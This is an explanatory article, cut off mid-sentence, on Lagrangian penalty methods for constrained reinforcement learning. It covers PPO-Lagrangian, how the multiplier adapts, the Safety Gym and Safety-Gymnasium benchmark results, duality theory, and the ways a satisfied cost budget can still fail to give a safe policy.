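# Lagrangian penalty methods for safe reinforcement learning and when they fail to prevent harm

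## Constrained reinforcement learning and the claim that it prevents harm

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an AI system to do well at a task while keeping a measured amount of unsafe behaviour under a fixed limit. Lagrangian penalty methods are among its most common techniques. They subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the system's score, increasing the penalty's weight when the system exceeds the limit and reducing it when the system stays under. Most experiments are run in simulation, though the intended uses include autonomous vehicles, healthcare and language models.

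Constrained reinforcement learning is meant to stop AI systems from doing harm. The central question for Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is how to "guarantee safety when we deploy RL in real-world applications". Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, describe the approach as "instrumental in guaranteeing the dependable operation of intelligent systems". But a training run only keeps a measured quantity under a limit in the training environment. Concluding that this prevents harm requires several further assumptions.

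### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a decision-maker by trial and error. For example, a small robot on a flat floor might have to reach a series of goals while avoiding circular zones marked as hazardous. The *agent* is the program that controls the robot. At each time step, it receives the *state*, a description of the current situation that includes the robot's speed and the locations of the goal and the zones. It then picks an *action*, which here combines a push forwards or backwards with a turn. The *environment*, which is everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state, partly by chance. In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of this loop, the probability of each new state depends only on the present state and action.

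Each step also yields a *reward*, a number that the designers define so that higher values mean better performance. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page defines this robot's reward as the decrease in its distance to the goal since the previous step, multiplied by a constant, plus a bonus each time it reaches the goal. The reward is therefore slightly positive when the robot moves closer to the goal and slightly negative when it moves away.

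The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training consists of changing the policy so as to raise the *return*, which is the total reward over a run:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ji and colleagues use a γ of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now. One policy can produce many different returns because both the policy and the environment involve chance. RL therefore aims to maximize the expected return J_R(π), which is the average return over all the runs that a policy π might produce.

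The robot's reward does not depend on the hazard zones. If the straight line to the goal crosses one, a policy trained only to maximize return will drive the robot through it.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number, the *cost*. The standard treatment is that of Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, who had engineering problems in mind: a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and must optimise one while the others stay within limits. In safe RL the cost is whatever the designers record at each step to mark unsafe behaviour. For the robot it is 1 on a step inside a hazard zone and 0 on any other step. Costs add up over a run as rewards do, which gives an expected total cost J_C(π), and the designers set a *budget* d for it. The problem is then:

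maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy that stays within the budget is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Designers can give each kind of unsafe behaviour its own cost and budget. Gu and colleagues also describe other constraints, such as a limit on the probability of a large total cost.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is no longer guaranteed when there is a budget for expected cost. If a short route has a cost of 50, a detour has a cost of 0 and the budget is 25, the best policy takes the short route with probability one half.

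The meaning of d also depends on whether costs are discounted. A robot that spends 2.5% of its time in hazard zones accumulates a cost of 25 over 1,000 steps if every step counts equally, but about 2.5 with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The benchmarks discussed below report undiscounted totals.

### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

A designer could do without the second number and write one reward by hand, subtracting a fixed penalty for every step in a hazard zone. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. The robot learns to go straight through the zones if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. A fixed penalty also doesn't account for any requirement to stay safe during training.

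OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In constrained RL, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. In a Lagrangian method, this adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ.

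Roy and colleagues, at the video-game company Ubisoft, measured how hard it is to choose penalties by hand. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, and trained a new agent for every combination. When the marker was the only requirement, every penalty produced an agent that met it, and many of those agents also navigated well. When lava was added, only two of 49 agents met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. These results suggest that guessing the right penalties becomes much harder as requirements are added, though they come from one task and a coarse grid, and Roy and colleagues grant that expert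 knowledge or a better search would ease the problem.

Ray and colleagues also argue that safety usually has a saturation point, past which lowering the cost no longer makes the system safer in any useful sense. A budget specifies that point directly, whereas a weighted sum of objectives has no standard place for it. They conjecture that costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is of little help with the next, but a cost for striking a person applies to both.

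Critics say that this approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to specify the cost, and a mistake there can make the agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. That would spare designers from writing the cost by hand, but the learned cost could still be wrong.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

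Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym because papers on safe RL each used their own environments, which made the methods hard to compare. It is a set of physics simulations with three robots: Point, which slides and turns on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The robot's task is to travel to a series of places (Goal), press a series of buttons (Button) or move a box (Push). Each combination of robot and task comes in a version with no dangers, one with some and one with many, so 18 environments have constraints. The dangers are hazard zones (circles on the floor that the robot can pass through), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode so that an agent cannot rely on a memorised route.

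By default, the cost of a step is 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 if it does not. Ray and colleagues combined all the dangers into a single cost of this kind for their experiments. Touching the edge of a hazard zone therefore counts the same as sitting in the middle of it, and touching two dangers at once counts the same as touching one. The first constrained version of Goal, the running example here, has eight hazard zones and one vase. Knocking the vase about adds no cost.

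They were as concerned about accidents during training as about the finished policy. They recommend reporting the final return, the final cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. They admit that standard methods that don't store past experience must keep having accidents to learn from them, though these accidents hurt nobody in a simulator.

PPO-Lagrangian adds the adjustable penalty to a standard training algorithm called PPO. In Ray and colleagues' results, this reduced overshoot of the budget as intended, to under 3% of plain PPO's on average across the 18 environments. But it also cut the average return to 24% of PPO's, and the return with the four-legged robot was roughly zero. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had proposed a more elaborate method that aims to keep every policy close to the budget throughout training, but its overshoot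 on Safety Gym was still 59% of PPO's. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and repeated each run only three times, so the exact figures are approximate, but the gaps are too large for this to explain them.

The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) listed Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks for safe RL. However, Safety Gym relied on a software library that lost support after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt and enlarged the benchmark as Safety-Gymnasium, whose interface returns each step's reward and cost as two separate numbers, according to its documentation. They kept the original robots and tasks and added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", camera-only tasks, teams of agents, and robot hands with restricted finger joints. In the new velocity tasks, a simulated body earns reward for running fast and incurs a cost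 of 1 on each step above a speed limit.

The table gives results from Ji and colleagues for a budget of 25. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. The Goal rows use the version with eight hazard zones.

| Task | PPO return | PPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 26.3 | 48.2 | 12.5 | 37.6 |
| Car, Goal | 32.6 | 58.9 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| Doggo, Goal | 43.1 | 57.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
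| HalfCheetah, velocity | 7,014 | 933 | 3,025 | 0.0 |

### What a budget of 25 permits

Ray and colleagues set d at 25, and Ji and colleagues kept the figure. A Goal episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step has a cost of 0 or 1, so a limit of 25 lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time in hazard zones. The limit applies to the average over episodes. A robot can therefore meet it by spending 25 steps in a zone in every episode, 250 steps in one episode out of ten, or all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 40, as long as it stays out of the zones in the other episodes.

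A budget of 25 is much more demanding for some tasks than for others. The Point robot, trained with plain PPO on a reward that doesn't include the cost, incurs a cost of about 48 per episode, so meeting the budget requires it to cut its time in the zones by roughly half. HalfCheetah without a constraint breaks the speed limit on 933 steps per episode, and the same budget requires a cut of more than 97%. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers often set the budget arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive it is for the task. When they lowered the budget for Point's Goal task from 25 to 10, the average return of PPO-Lagrangian fell from 22.8 to 6.6.

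With a budget of 25, Spoor and colleagues measured an average cost of 25.5 in that task, while Ji and colleagues reported 37.6 and a much lower return. The task, budget and algorithm are nominally the same, but the code and averaging method differ, so a single benchmark figure is weak evidence.

### From a satisfied constraint to prevented harm

Ray and colleagues explain how these numbers relate to harm. Making a system safe means reducing or avoiding harm, which engineers do in practice by keeping the system away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. A constraint is a natural way to express that requirement. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product and could injure people working nearby. Suppose such an arm has met its constraint in training, and its owners conclude that it will not hurt anyone on the factory floor.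 Their conclusion depends on five premises.

1. **Training finds a policy within the budget.** The formula above defines the policy that the designers want. The algorithm has to arrive at one that really does keep its expected cost at or below d.
2. **The policy put into use is the one the guarantee covers.** A proof may concern an average over all the policies that training passed through, while the factory runs the single policy left at the end.
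3. **A bound on expected cost is strong enough.** Keeping the average low has to rule out the outcomes that people fear, including rare and very bad ones.
4. **The cost records the harm.** Whatever injures people or breaks things has to show up in the cost, unlike the vase that the robot can hit for free.
5. **The environment in use is the environment of training.** The floor, the people and the arm itself have to behave as they did when the algorithm measured the cost. Ji and colleagues themselves caution that results from their simulations may transfer only partly to complex real-world applications.

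## How the Lagrangian penalty works

The size of the penalty, λ, largely determines whether training finds a policy within the budget. A Lagrangian method searches for the value of λ while training the policy.

### Turning a limit into a penalty

The designers want the policy with the highest expected return J_R(π) among those whose expected cost J_C(π) is at most d. Ordinary RL algorithms maximise a single number and have no way to respect a limit on a second one. The Lagrangian merges the two:

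L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0

The term in brackets is the excess, the amount by which expected cost exceeds the budget. A policy loses λ for every unit it is over the budget and gains λ for every unit it is under. The method comes from general optimisation theory. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* defines the Lagrangian of any constrained problem as a weighted sum of its objective and its constraints.

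The link with the original problem is easiest to see as a game. Suppose a designer picks a policy, and an opponent then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over the budget, the opponent can choose an enormous λ and push L down without limit. If the policy is within the budget, the excess is zero or negative, so a positive λ can't lower L. The opponent does best with λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_R(π). A designer who foresees this will consider only feasible policies and take the one with the highest return. The constrained problem is therefore the same as

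max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

Lagrangian algorithms reverse this order. They fix λ, look for the best policy at that value, and then change λ. This turns the search for a policy into ordinary RL. Because λd is the same for every policy, maximising L means maximising J_R(π) − λJ_C(π), which is the expected return when the reward at each step is r − λc instead of r. For the robot on the flat floor, the reward for every step in a hazard zone is now λ lower, and any standard algorithm can learn from the altered reward. Reversing the order does no harm if both orders lead to the same value, a property called zero duality gap. Spoor and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that constrained RL has this property.

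### λ as a price and as a slope

In the earlier example, the short route has a cost of 50 and the detour has a cost of 0. If the short route has a return of 30 and the detour 20, the short route gains 10 units of return for 50 units of cost, or 0.2 per unit. With λ at 0.1, the short route's penalised return is 30 − 5 = 25, so the agent prefers it to the detour, which stays at 20. With λ at 0.3, the short route's penalised return falls to 30 − 15 = 15, and the agent prefers the detour. The two routes tie at λ = 0.2. Because λ is the amount of return subtracted for each unit of cost, the agent accepts a cost only when it gains more than λ units of return per unit of cost.

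The best expected return rises by the same 0.2 for each extra unit of budget. With a budget of d, the best policy takes the short route with probability d/50, and its expected return is 20 + 0.2d. Once d reaches 50, the agent can take the short route every time, so more budget doesn't raise the return and the right λ is zero.

The lecture notes *The method of Lagrange multipliers* state the general theorem that, for smooth problems, the derivative of the best achievable value with respect to a constraint's level equals the multiplier at the optimum. Economists call this multiplier a shadow price. For a factory with a limited supply of steel, it is the most the factory should pay for one more tonne.

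The right λ is hard to choose because it depends on the task, the budget and the units. It changes with the budget because the curve of best return against budget usually bends, so a robot can make its first cuts in cost with little loss of return but can make its last ones only by giving up much of the task. If a designer doubles every reward, the right λ doubles too, though the danger is the same. A designer who fixes λ in advance has to guess the slope of an unknown curve, whereas an adaptive method adjusts λ using the costs that the policy incurs.

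### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO improves a neural-network policy in many small steps. PPO-Lagrangian keeps its machinery, adding the cost to what the policy update tries to improve and a rule for changing λ. OmniSafe is an open-source library of safe RL algorithms, and its guide, OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, describes a cycle that repeats until training stops:

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes and record the reward and cost of each step. Spoor and colleagues used 20,000 steps per round, which makes 20 episodes of the Goal task.
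2. Estimate two *advantages* for each action. The reward advantage A_R is how much more reward the agent can expect after this action than the policy averages from the same state, and the cost advantage A_C is the same comparison for cost. Two extra neural networks, the *critics*, learn to predict future reward and future cost and so supply the averages.
3. Compute (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ) for each action. Change the policy so that actions with a positive result become more likely and actions with a negative result less likely. PPO keeps this change small, typically by removing any benefit from moving an action's probability by more than 20% in one round.
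4. Take the average total cost per episode as the estimate of J_C, and set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)). Here η is the *learning rate*, which determines how far λ moves per unit of excess.

Suppose cutting across the corner of a hazard zone has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. With λ at 0.5, the combined advantage is (2 − 1.5)/1.5, or about 0.33, and the policy learns to cut the corner more often. With λ at 1, it is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, and the policy learns to go around. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large λ from making the whole update large, without changing the sign of either result. It does this by scaling the reward and cost weights so that they sum to 1. At λ = 1 each weight is one half, and at λ = 4 the reward weight is one fifth and the cost weight is four fifths.

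The rule in step 4 follows from the Lagrangian. When λ rises by a small amount, L falls by that amount times the excess. The opponent in the game chooses λ to minimize L, so λ should rise when the excess is positive and fall when it is negative, in proportion to the excess. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, since a negative λ would reward the robot for entering hazard zones.

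Suppose the budget is 25, the learning rate is 0.035, λ starts at 1, and the first round's episodes have an average cost of 40. The excess is 15, so λ rises to 1 + 0.035 × 15 = 1.525. The heavier penalty shifts the policy toward lower-cost behavior, and the next round's average cost is 20. The excess is now −5, so λ falls to 1.525 − 0.035 × 5 = 1.35. λ stops changing only if the average cost settles at exactly 25, or if λ reaches zero and the cost stays at or below 25 without any penalty.

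λ is a running total. Unless it hits zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of every excess so far. In this example, one round at a cost of 40 added 0.525 to λ, and it would take three rounds at a cost of 20 to remove it. The penalty therefore lags behind the policy's current behaviour, and the cost can swing above and below the budget.

Working software departs from this textbook version. OmniSafe's code updates λ before the policy instead of after it, though both updates use the same episodes. It also passes the excess to an optimiser of the user's choice, which determines the actual step and can make it very different from the plain rule's. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to another library, gives a budget of 25, a starting λ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. It uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. In SafePO's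 own illustration the episode cost is 50, so the plain rule would add 0.875 to λ. Adam's first step adds about 0.035, however large the excess is. Two papers can therefore report the same learning rate and have penalties that grow at very different speeds.

With the Lagrangian method, the designer no longer has to guess the penalty λ but still has to choose its starting value and learning rate. OmniSafe's guide warns that the method is sensitive to these settings. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may violate the constraint. The guide gives this warning even though it also lists among its quick facts that the "Lagrangian Method turns unsafe algorithm to a safe one".

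### From Altman to Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Vivek Borkar's *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2005) gave a learning rule for the constrained model from Altman's 1999 book. According to Spoor and colleagues, the algorithm updates the critic and policy quickly and λ slowly, and Borkar proved that λ then converges to its optimal value. The difference in speed matters because the excess is a useful guide to λ only after the policy has had time to respond to the current penalty.

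*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) extended the idea to neural-network policies and a wider class of constraints. Training a critic requires a discounted cost, but a designer may want to limit something else, such as a robot's average motor torque. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the policy on the discounted cost and adjust λ using the designer's constraint. Spoor and colleagues' version of PPO-Lagrangian does the same, training its cost critic with a discount factor of 0.99 but adjusting λ using the episode's undiscounted total cost.

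Tessler and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges, with probability one, to a policy that satisfies the constraint. The proof requires the learning rates to shrink over time in a particular way, with the rate for λ becoming negligible relative to the rate for the policy. It also assumes that if no small change to a policy can reduce its discounted cost, that policy is already within the budget. Their example is a robot that applies no torque, which meets any torque limit. The guarantee holds if training can reach such a policy from any starting point. It could fail for a robot in the middle of a hazard zone so wide that no small change in behaviour gets it out. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that, without the assumption, the algorithm may settle on a policy that breaks the constraint.

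Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only a feasible policy, which may not be the best one. It also doesn't cover the usual practice, because it requires a learning rate that shrinks, and a constant rate, such as 0.035, does not. In Tessler and colleagues' own robot experiments, the rate fell by at most about 0.1% over a run.

Those experiments compared fixed penalties (λ = 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100) with the adaptive one on six simulated robots. The aim was to prolong the motors' life by keeping average torque below 25% of the maximum.

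| Robot | Torque, no penalty | Reward, no penalty | Torque, λ = 0.1 | Reward, λ = 0.1 | Torque, adaptive | Reward, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94 | 32.8% | 17 | 24.0% | 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 3,364 | 13.6% | 824 | 25.2% | 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 2,611 | 15.7% | 866 | 26.0% | 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617 | 28.5% | 1,152 | 24.3% | 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 2,990 | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547 |
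| Ant | 36.7% | 1,313 | 16.6% | 1,012 | 15.2% | 1,032 |

The same fixed penalty of 0.1 was too weak to keep Swimmer and Humanoid under the limit, but so strong for HalfCheetah that it earned no reward. Tessler and colleagues give two reasons. First, a penalty large enough to affect robots that earn large rewards overwhelms robots that earn small ones. Second, rewards grow during training, so a penalty that suits the finished policy may dominate at the start, when rewards are still small. The agent then learns only to avoid cost and gets stuck.

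The adaptive penalty did better overall, but the table supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem might suggest. Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah all finished slightly over the 25% torque limit, which Tessler and colleagues describe as near feasible. Walker2d was already under the limit with no penalty, and the adaptive method left it with slightly more torque and less than a fifth of the reward. The fixed penalties tested were also far apart, so a finer search might have found better ones.

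### Lagrangian methods against Constrained Policy Optimization

Lagrangian methods got their reputation as a strong baseline from Safety Gym. The main alternative was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which also uses a penalty coefficient but calculates it from scratch at each update. This should avoid the lag in λ. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method, but two years later Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found that Lagrangian methods enforced them better than CPO.

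The table adds CPO's return and the results for TRPO-Lagrangian, which builds on an older relative of PPO, to the averages given earlier. Violation means overshoot of the budget:

| Algorithm | Return, relative to PPO | Violation, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues still rank it lower because they treat every agent that breaks the constraint as worse than every agent that meets it. This rule is reasonable if the budget represents a real safety requirement, but the ranking would be less clear to someone willing to trade a little safety for a lot of performance.

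They attribute CPO's violations to errors in its approximations, which matter more in these environments than in the simpler ones used in 2017. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that was part of the original algorithm, so the comparison doesn't test the full version of CPO. The Lagrangian result has a weakness too, because an agent can get a low violation score either by avoiding dangers skilfully or by hardly attempting the task. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of PPO's return in the nine environments with some dangers and only 13% in the nine with many.

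### How much depends on λ and on the budget

Spoor and colleagues measured the effect of λ directly. The 2025 version of their study covered four navigation tasks with the Point robot, and the March 2026 revision added four speed-limit tasks. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They plotted the resulting costs and read off the fixed value that should just meet a given budget.

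They then trained policies with this "best" fixed λ, with the standard update described above, and with the PID rule, which can also respond to the current size and trend of the excess. They did this for two budgets per task and repeated everything with ten random seeds. That makes 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

They rescale the training signal so that reward and cost influence the policy equally when λ is 1, whatever their units. As a result, λ is not the literal amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. The rescaling removes the differences of scale that caused problems with Tessler and colleagues' fixed penalties, and should make one value of λ more likely to suit several tasks.

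The best fixed λ depended on both the task and the budget. With a budget of 25, it was 0.73 when the Point robot had to push a box and 4.33 when the robot had to press buttons. Cutting the budget from 25 to 10 raised the best λ in all four navigation tasks, and raising the budget from 25 to 400 lowered it in all four speed-limit tasks. The slope interpretation predicts this effect of the budget, because each further reduction in cost requires a larger sacrifice of return.

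Spoor and colleagues also drew each task's frontier, the curve of return against cost as λ varies, and found that its shape differs between tasks. One curve is steep at costs below about 20, where a slightly tighter budget greatly reduces return, and nearly flat above that. Another has much the same slope throughout. The curve for Hopper, a one-legged runner, is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every algorithm at several budgets, such as 15 and 40 for Point's Goal task.

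The table gives the final average costs in the navigation tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward for moving in a circle without leaving a permitted area.

| Task | Budget | Best fixed λ | Cost, fixed λ | Cost, standard update | Cost, PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 3.91 | 9.61 | 4.10 |
| Circle | 25 | 0.80 | 4.75 | 19.94 | 23.37 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 8.49 | 9.06 | 27.47 |
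| Goal | 25 | 2.31 | 25.48 | 25.52 | 30.84 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 11.39 | 7.78 | 15.56 |
| Button | 25 | 4.33 | 14.11 | 26.73 | 24.85 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 11.88 | 8.88 | 10.68 |
| Push | 25 | 0.73 | 28.05 | 25.35 | 20.36 |

In the Goal task with a budget of 25, every method exceeded the budget on average, though the fixed λ and the standard update did so by only about 2%. Across all 16 combinations of task and budget, the standard update exceeded the budget in four, by at most 11%, while the fixed λ and the PID rule each exceeded it in seven. The standard update therefore failed in a quarter of the combinations under the strict definition of "satisfied", but in almost none if an average within roughly a tenth of the budget counts.

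The 2025 version reported that the standard update matched the best fixed λ in two of its four tasks and beat it in the other two. With more tasks and a second budget, the results are more mixed. Among the methods that met the budget, the standard update had the highest return in seven combinations of task and budget, the PID rule in six and the fixed λ in two. The best method for a given task often changed with the budget. In theory, a fixed λ at the optimal value should do as well as an adaptive one, but the path that training takes also affects the result. With a budget of 25, the four-legged Ant had an average return of −2,602 under its supposedly best fixed λ, compared with 3,387 under the standard update.

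The PID rule's worst result was in the Goal task with a budget of 10, where it finished at a cost of 27.47, nearly three times the limit. Its return of 22.34 was close to the standard update's return with a budget of 25, so the tighter budget had little effect. This result is limited evidence about PID rules in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, which they describe as the most common in practice and which left out the response to the trend.

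That setting adds 0.0001 to λ per round for each lasting unit of excess, compared with 0.035 in the standard update. Over the 1,750 rounds of training, a constant excess of 20 would have raised λ by only 3.5, while the best fixed value for this budget was 4.67. Training may have been too short for λ to grow large enough.

Averages over ten seeds also hide failures in individual runs, which matter to anyone who trains only one policy. For HalfCheetah with a budget of 25, the PID rule had an average cost of 16.76 but a standard deviation of 28.28. Because costs can't be negative, a standard deviation that large with such a low average means at least one run finished far over the budget.

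Spoor and colleagues stress that Lagrangian methods do not strictly enforce constraints, and ask whether practitioners should train with a tighter budget than they need, which would leave a margin for unlucky runs. But a tighter budget can sharply reduce return, as it did in the Goal task with a budget of 10.

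## When the right multiplier does not give a safe policy

A policy trained with exactly the right λ for a given task and budget can still break the constraint. The theory behind Lagrangian methods identifies the best achievable return, but policies with very different costs can tie for the highest penalized return at that λ.

### The dual problem

For any λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that a policy can reach:

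D(λ) = max over π of [ J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ]

Let P* be the highest expected return of any feasible policy. For every λ, D(λ) is an upper bound on P*, a property called weak duality. This holds because the maximisation includes the best feasible policy, and the penalty term can't reduce its score since that policy is within the budget. The dual problem is to find λ*, the value that gives the lowest bound, D*.

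In the two-route example (returns of 30 and 20, costs of 50 and 0) with a budget of 25, the Lagrangian is 30 − 25λ for the short route and 20 + 25λ for the detour, and D(λ) is the larger of the two. It is 30 at λ = 0, 27.5 at λ = 0.1, 25 at λ = 0.2 and 27.5 at λ = 0.3. The lowest bound, 25, is exact because the best policy within the budget takes the short route half the time and has an expected return of 25.

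The dual problem looks much easier than the original. It has one unknown per constraint, whereas a neural-network policy has thousands or more. D is also convex, because the Lagrangian for each policy is linear in λ and the maximum of linear functions is convex. Any local minimum of D is therefore a global minimum. The standard update of λ takes approximate downhill steps on D.

All this is useful only if the duality gap, D* − P*, is zero. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is zero in constrained RL in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*.

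### Why the gap is zero

The result is surprising because averaging two policies' action probabilities doesn't generally average their costs or returns. Suppose a robot enters a hazard zone only if it turns left at two junctions in a row. A policy that always turns left enters the zone in every run, and a policy that always turns right never does. A policy that turns left half the time at each junction enters in a quarter of runs, while the average of the first two policies' rates is a half.

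Paternain and colleagues get around this by describing a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × Pr(state s and action a at step t)

Expected return is then the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Expected cost has the same form, with c in place of r, so both are linear in ρ. For ρ to be a possible set of visits, the visits to each state must equal the share of runs that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere, and this condition is also linear. Written in terms of ρ, the constrained problem is therefore a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

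Any average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows how to recover that policy by dividing ρ(s, a) by the total visits to s. At the first junction, a robot following the recovered policy turns left half the time. Only the left-turning policy ever reaches the second junction, so the robot always turns left there. It enters the zone in half of all runs, which matches the average for the two original policies.

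This closes the gap because it makes the curve of best return against budget concave. Averaging the occupancy measures of the policies at any two points on the curve gives a policy with the average cost and the average return, so the curve can't dip below the straight line between those points. D(λ) is the height, at budget d, of the straight line of slope λ that rests on top of the curve. Because the curve is concave, one of these lines touches it at d. The slope of that line is λ*, and its height at d is P*.

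If the agent could use only deterministic policies, the best return in the example would be 20 for every budget below 50 and would jump to 30 at 50. The straight line that touches this curve from above at budgets of 0 and 50 would still pass through 25 at a budget of 25, which is 5 more than any deterministic policy could earn within that budget.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, as well as *Slater's condition*, which holds when some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* calls this condition mild because designers usually know such a policy in advance. For example, a robot parked outside every hazard zone has a cost of 0, well under a budget of 25.

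The condition also limits how large λ* can be. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, state the bound for a known safe policy:

λ* ≤ (best feasible return − return of the safe policy) / (amount by which the safe policy is under budget)

For the detour, the bound is (25 − 20)/25 = 0.2, which equals λ*. If the only known safe policy had the same return but a cost of 24, the bound would be 5. A designer who wants no unsafe steps would set the budget to zero, which fails Slater's condition because no policy can have a cost below zero. With finitely many states and actions, the duality gap is still zero, as it is for every linear program with a solution, but the bound on λ* no longer applies.

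The theorem also covers all possible policies, whereas training searches only those that a particular network can represent. Paternain and colleagues prove that if the network's action probabilities can match those of any policy to within a total error of ε in every state, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, rewards and costs of at most 1, a multiplier of 1 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most 2, compared with a maximum possible return of 100.

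They concede that common policies often aren't this flexible, because the network outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. Such a policy can't represent an even choice between steering left and right of an obstacle, and its most likely action would be to drive straight at the obstacle.

Their own experiment shows the effect on a small scale. An agent on a grid had to reach a goal by one of two bridges while avoiding the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap nearly vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each λ. It shrank more slowly when they took a single learning step per round. The gap grew when they made the agent treat groups of neighbouring squares as one, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn the task.

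### Budgets that no policy can meet

If no policy meets the budget, raising λ lowers the Lagrangian of every policy without limit, so the dual problem is unbounded below. For example, if the lowest achievable cost is 30 and the budget is 25, the excess is at least 5 in every round. With a learning rate of 0.035, the plain update then raises λ by at least 0.175 per round, so λ would be above 300 after 1,750 rounds.

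The algorithm gives no error message when this happens. In PPO-Lagrangian, the reward's weight in the policy update shrinks towards zero, and the agent eventually learns only to reduce cost. A λ that keeps climbing is a warning sign, but it is hard to distinguish from a λ that started too low and is still rising towards a finite value.

For problems with a single constraint, Szepesvári describes checking directly whether the budget is feasible by finding the policy with the lowest cost, ignoring the reward, and comparing that cost with the budget. With a neural network, finding a policy that meets the budget proves that the budget is feasible, but failing to find one may just mean that training went badly.

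### A tie between safe and unsafe policies

Even if the budget is feasible and the duality gap is zero, computing λ*, fixing it, and using ordinary RL to find the policy with the highest penalised return may not produce a safe policy. Szepesvári calls the argument that it will "seriously flawed", and Ding and colleagues call it the scalarisation fallacy.

The optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies may do so too. In the two-route example, both routes and every mixture of them score equally at λ* = 0.2, so ordinary RL could return any of these policies. One of them always takes the short route, at twice the permitted cost.

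*Complementary slackness* separates the right policies from the others. At the optimum,

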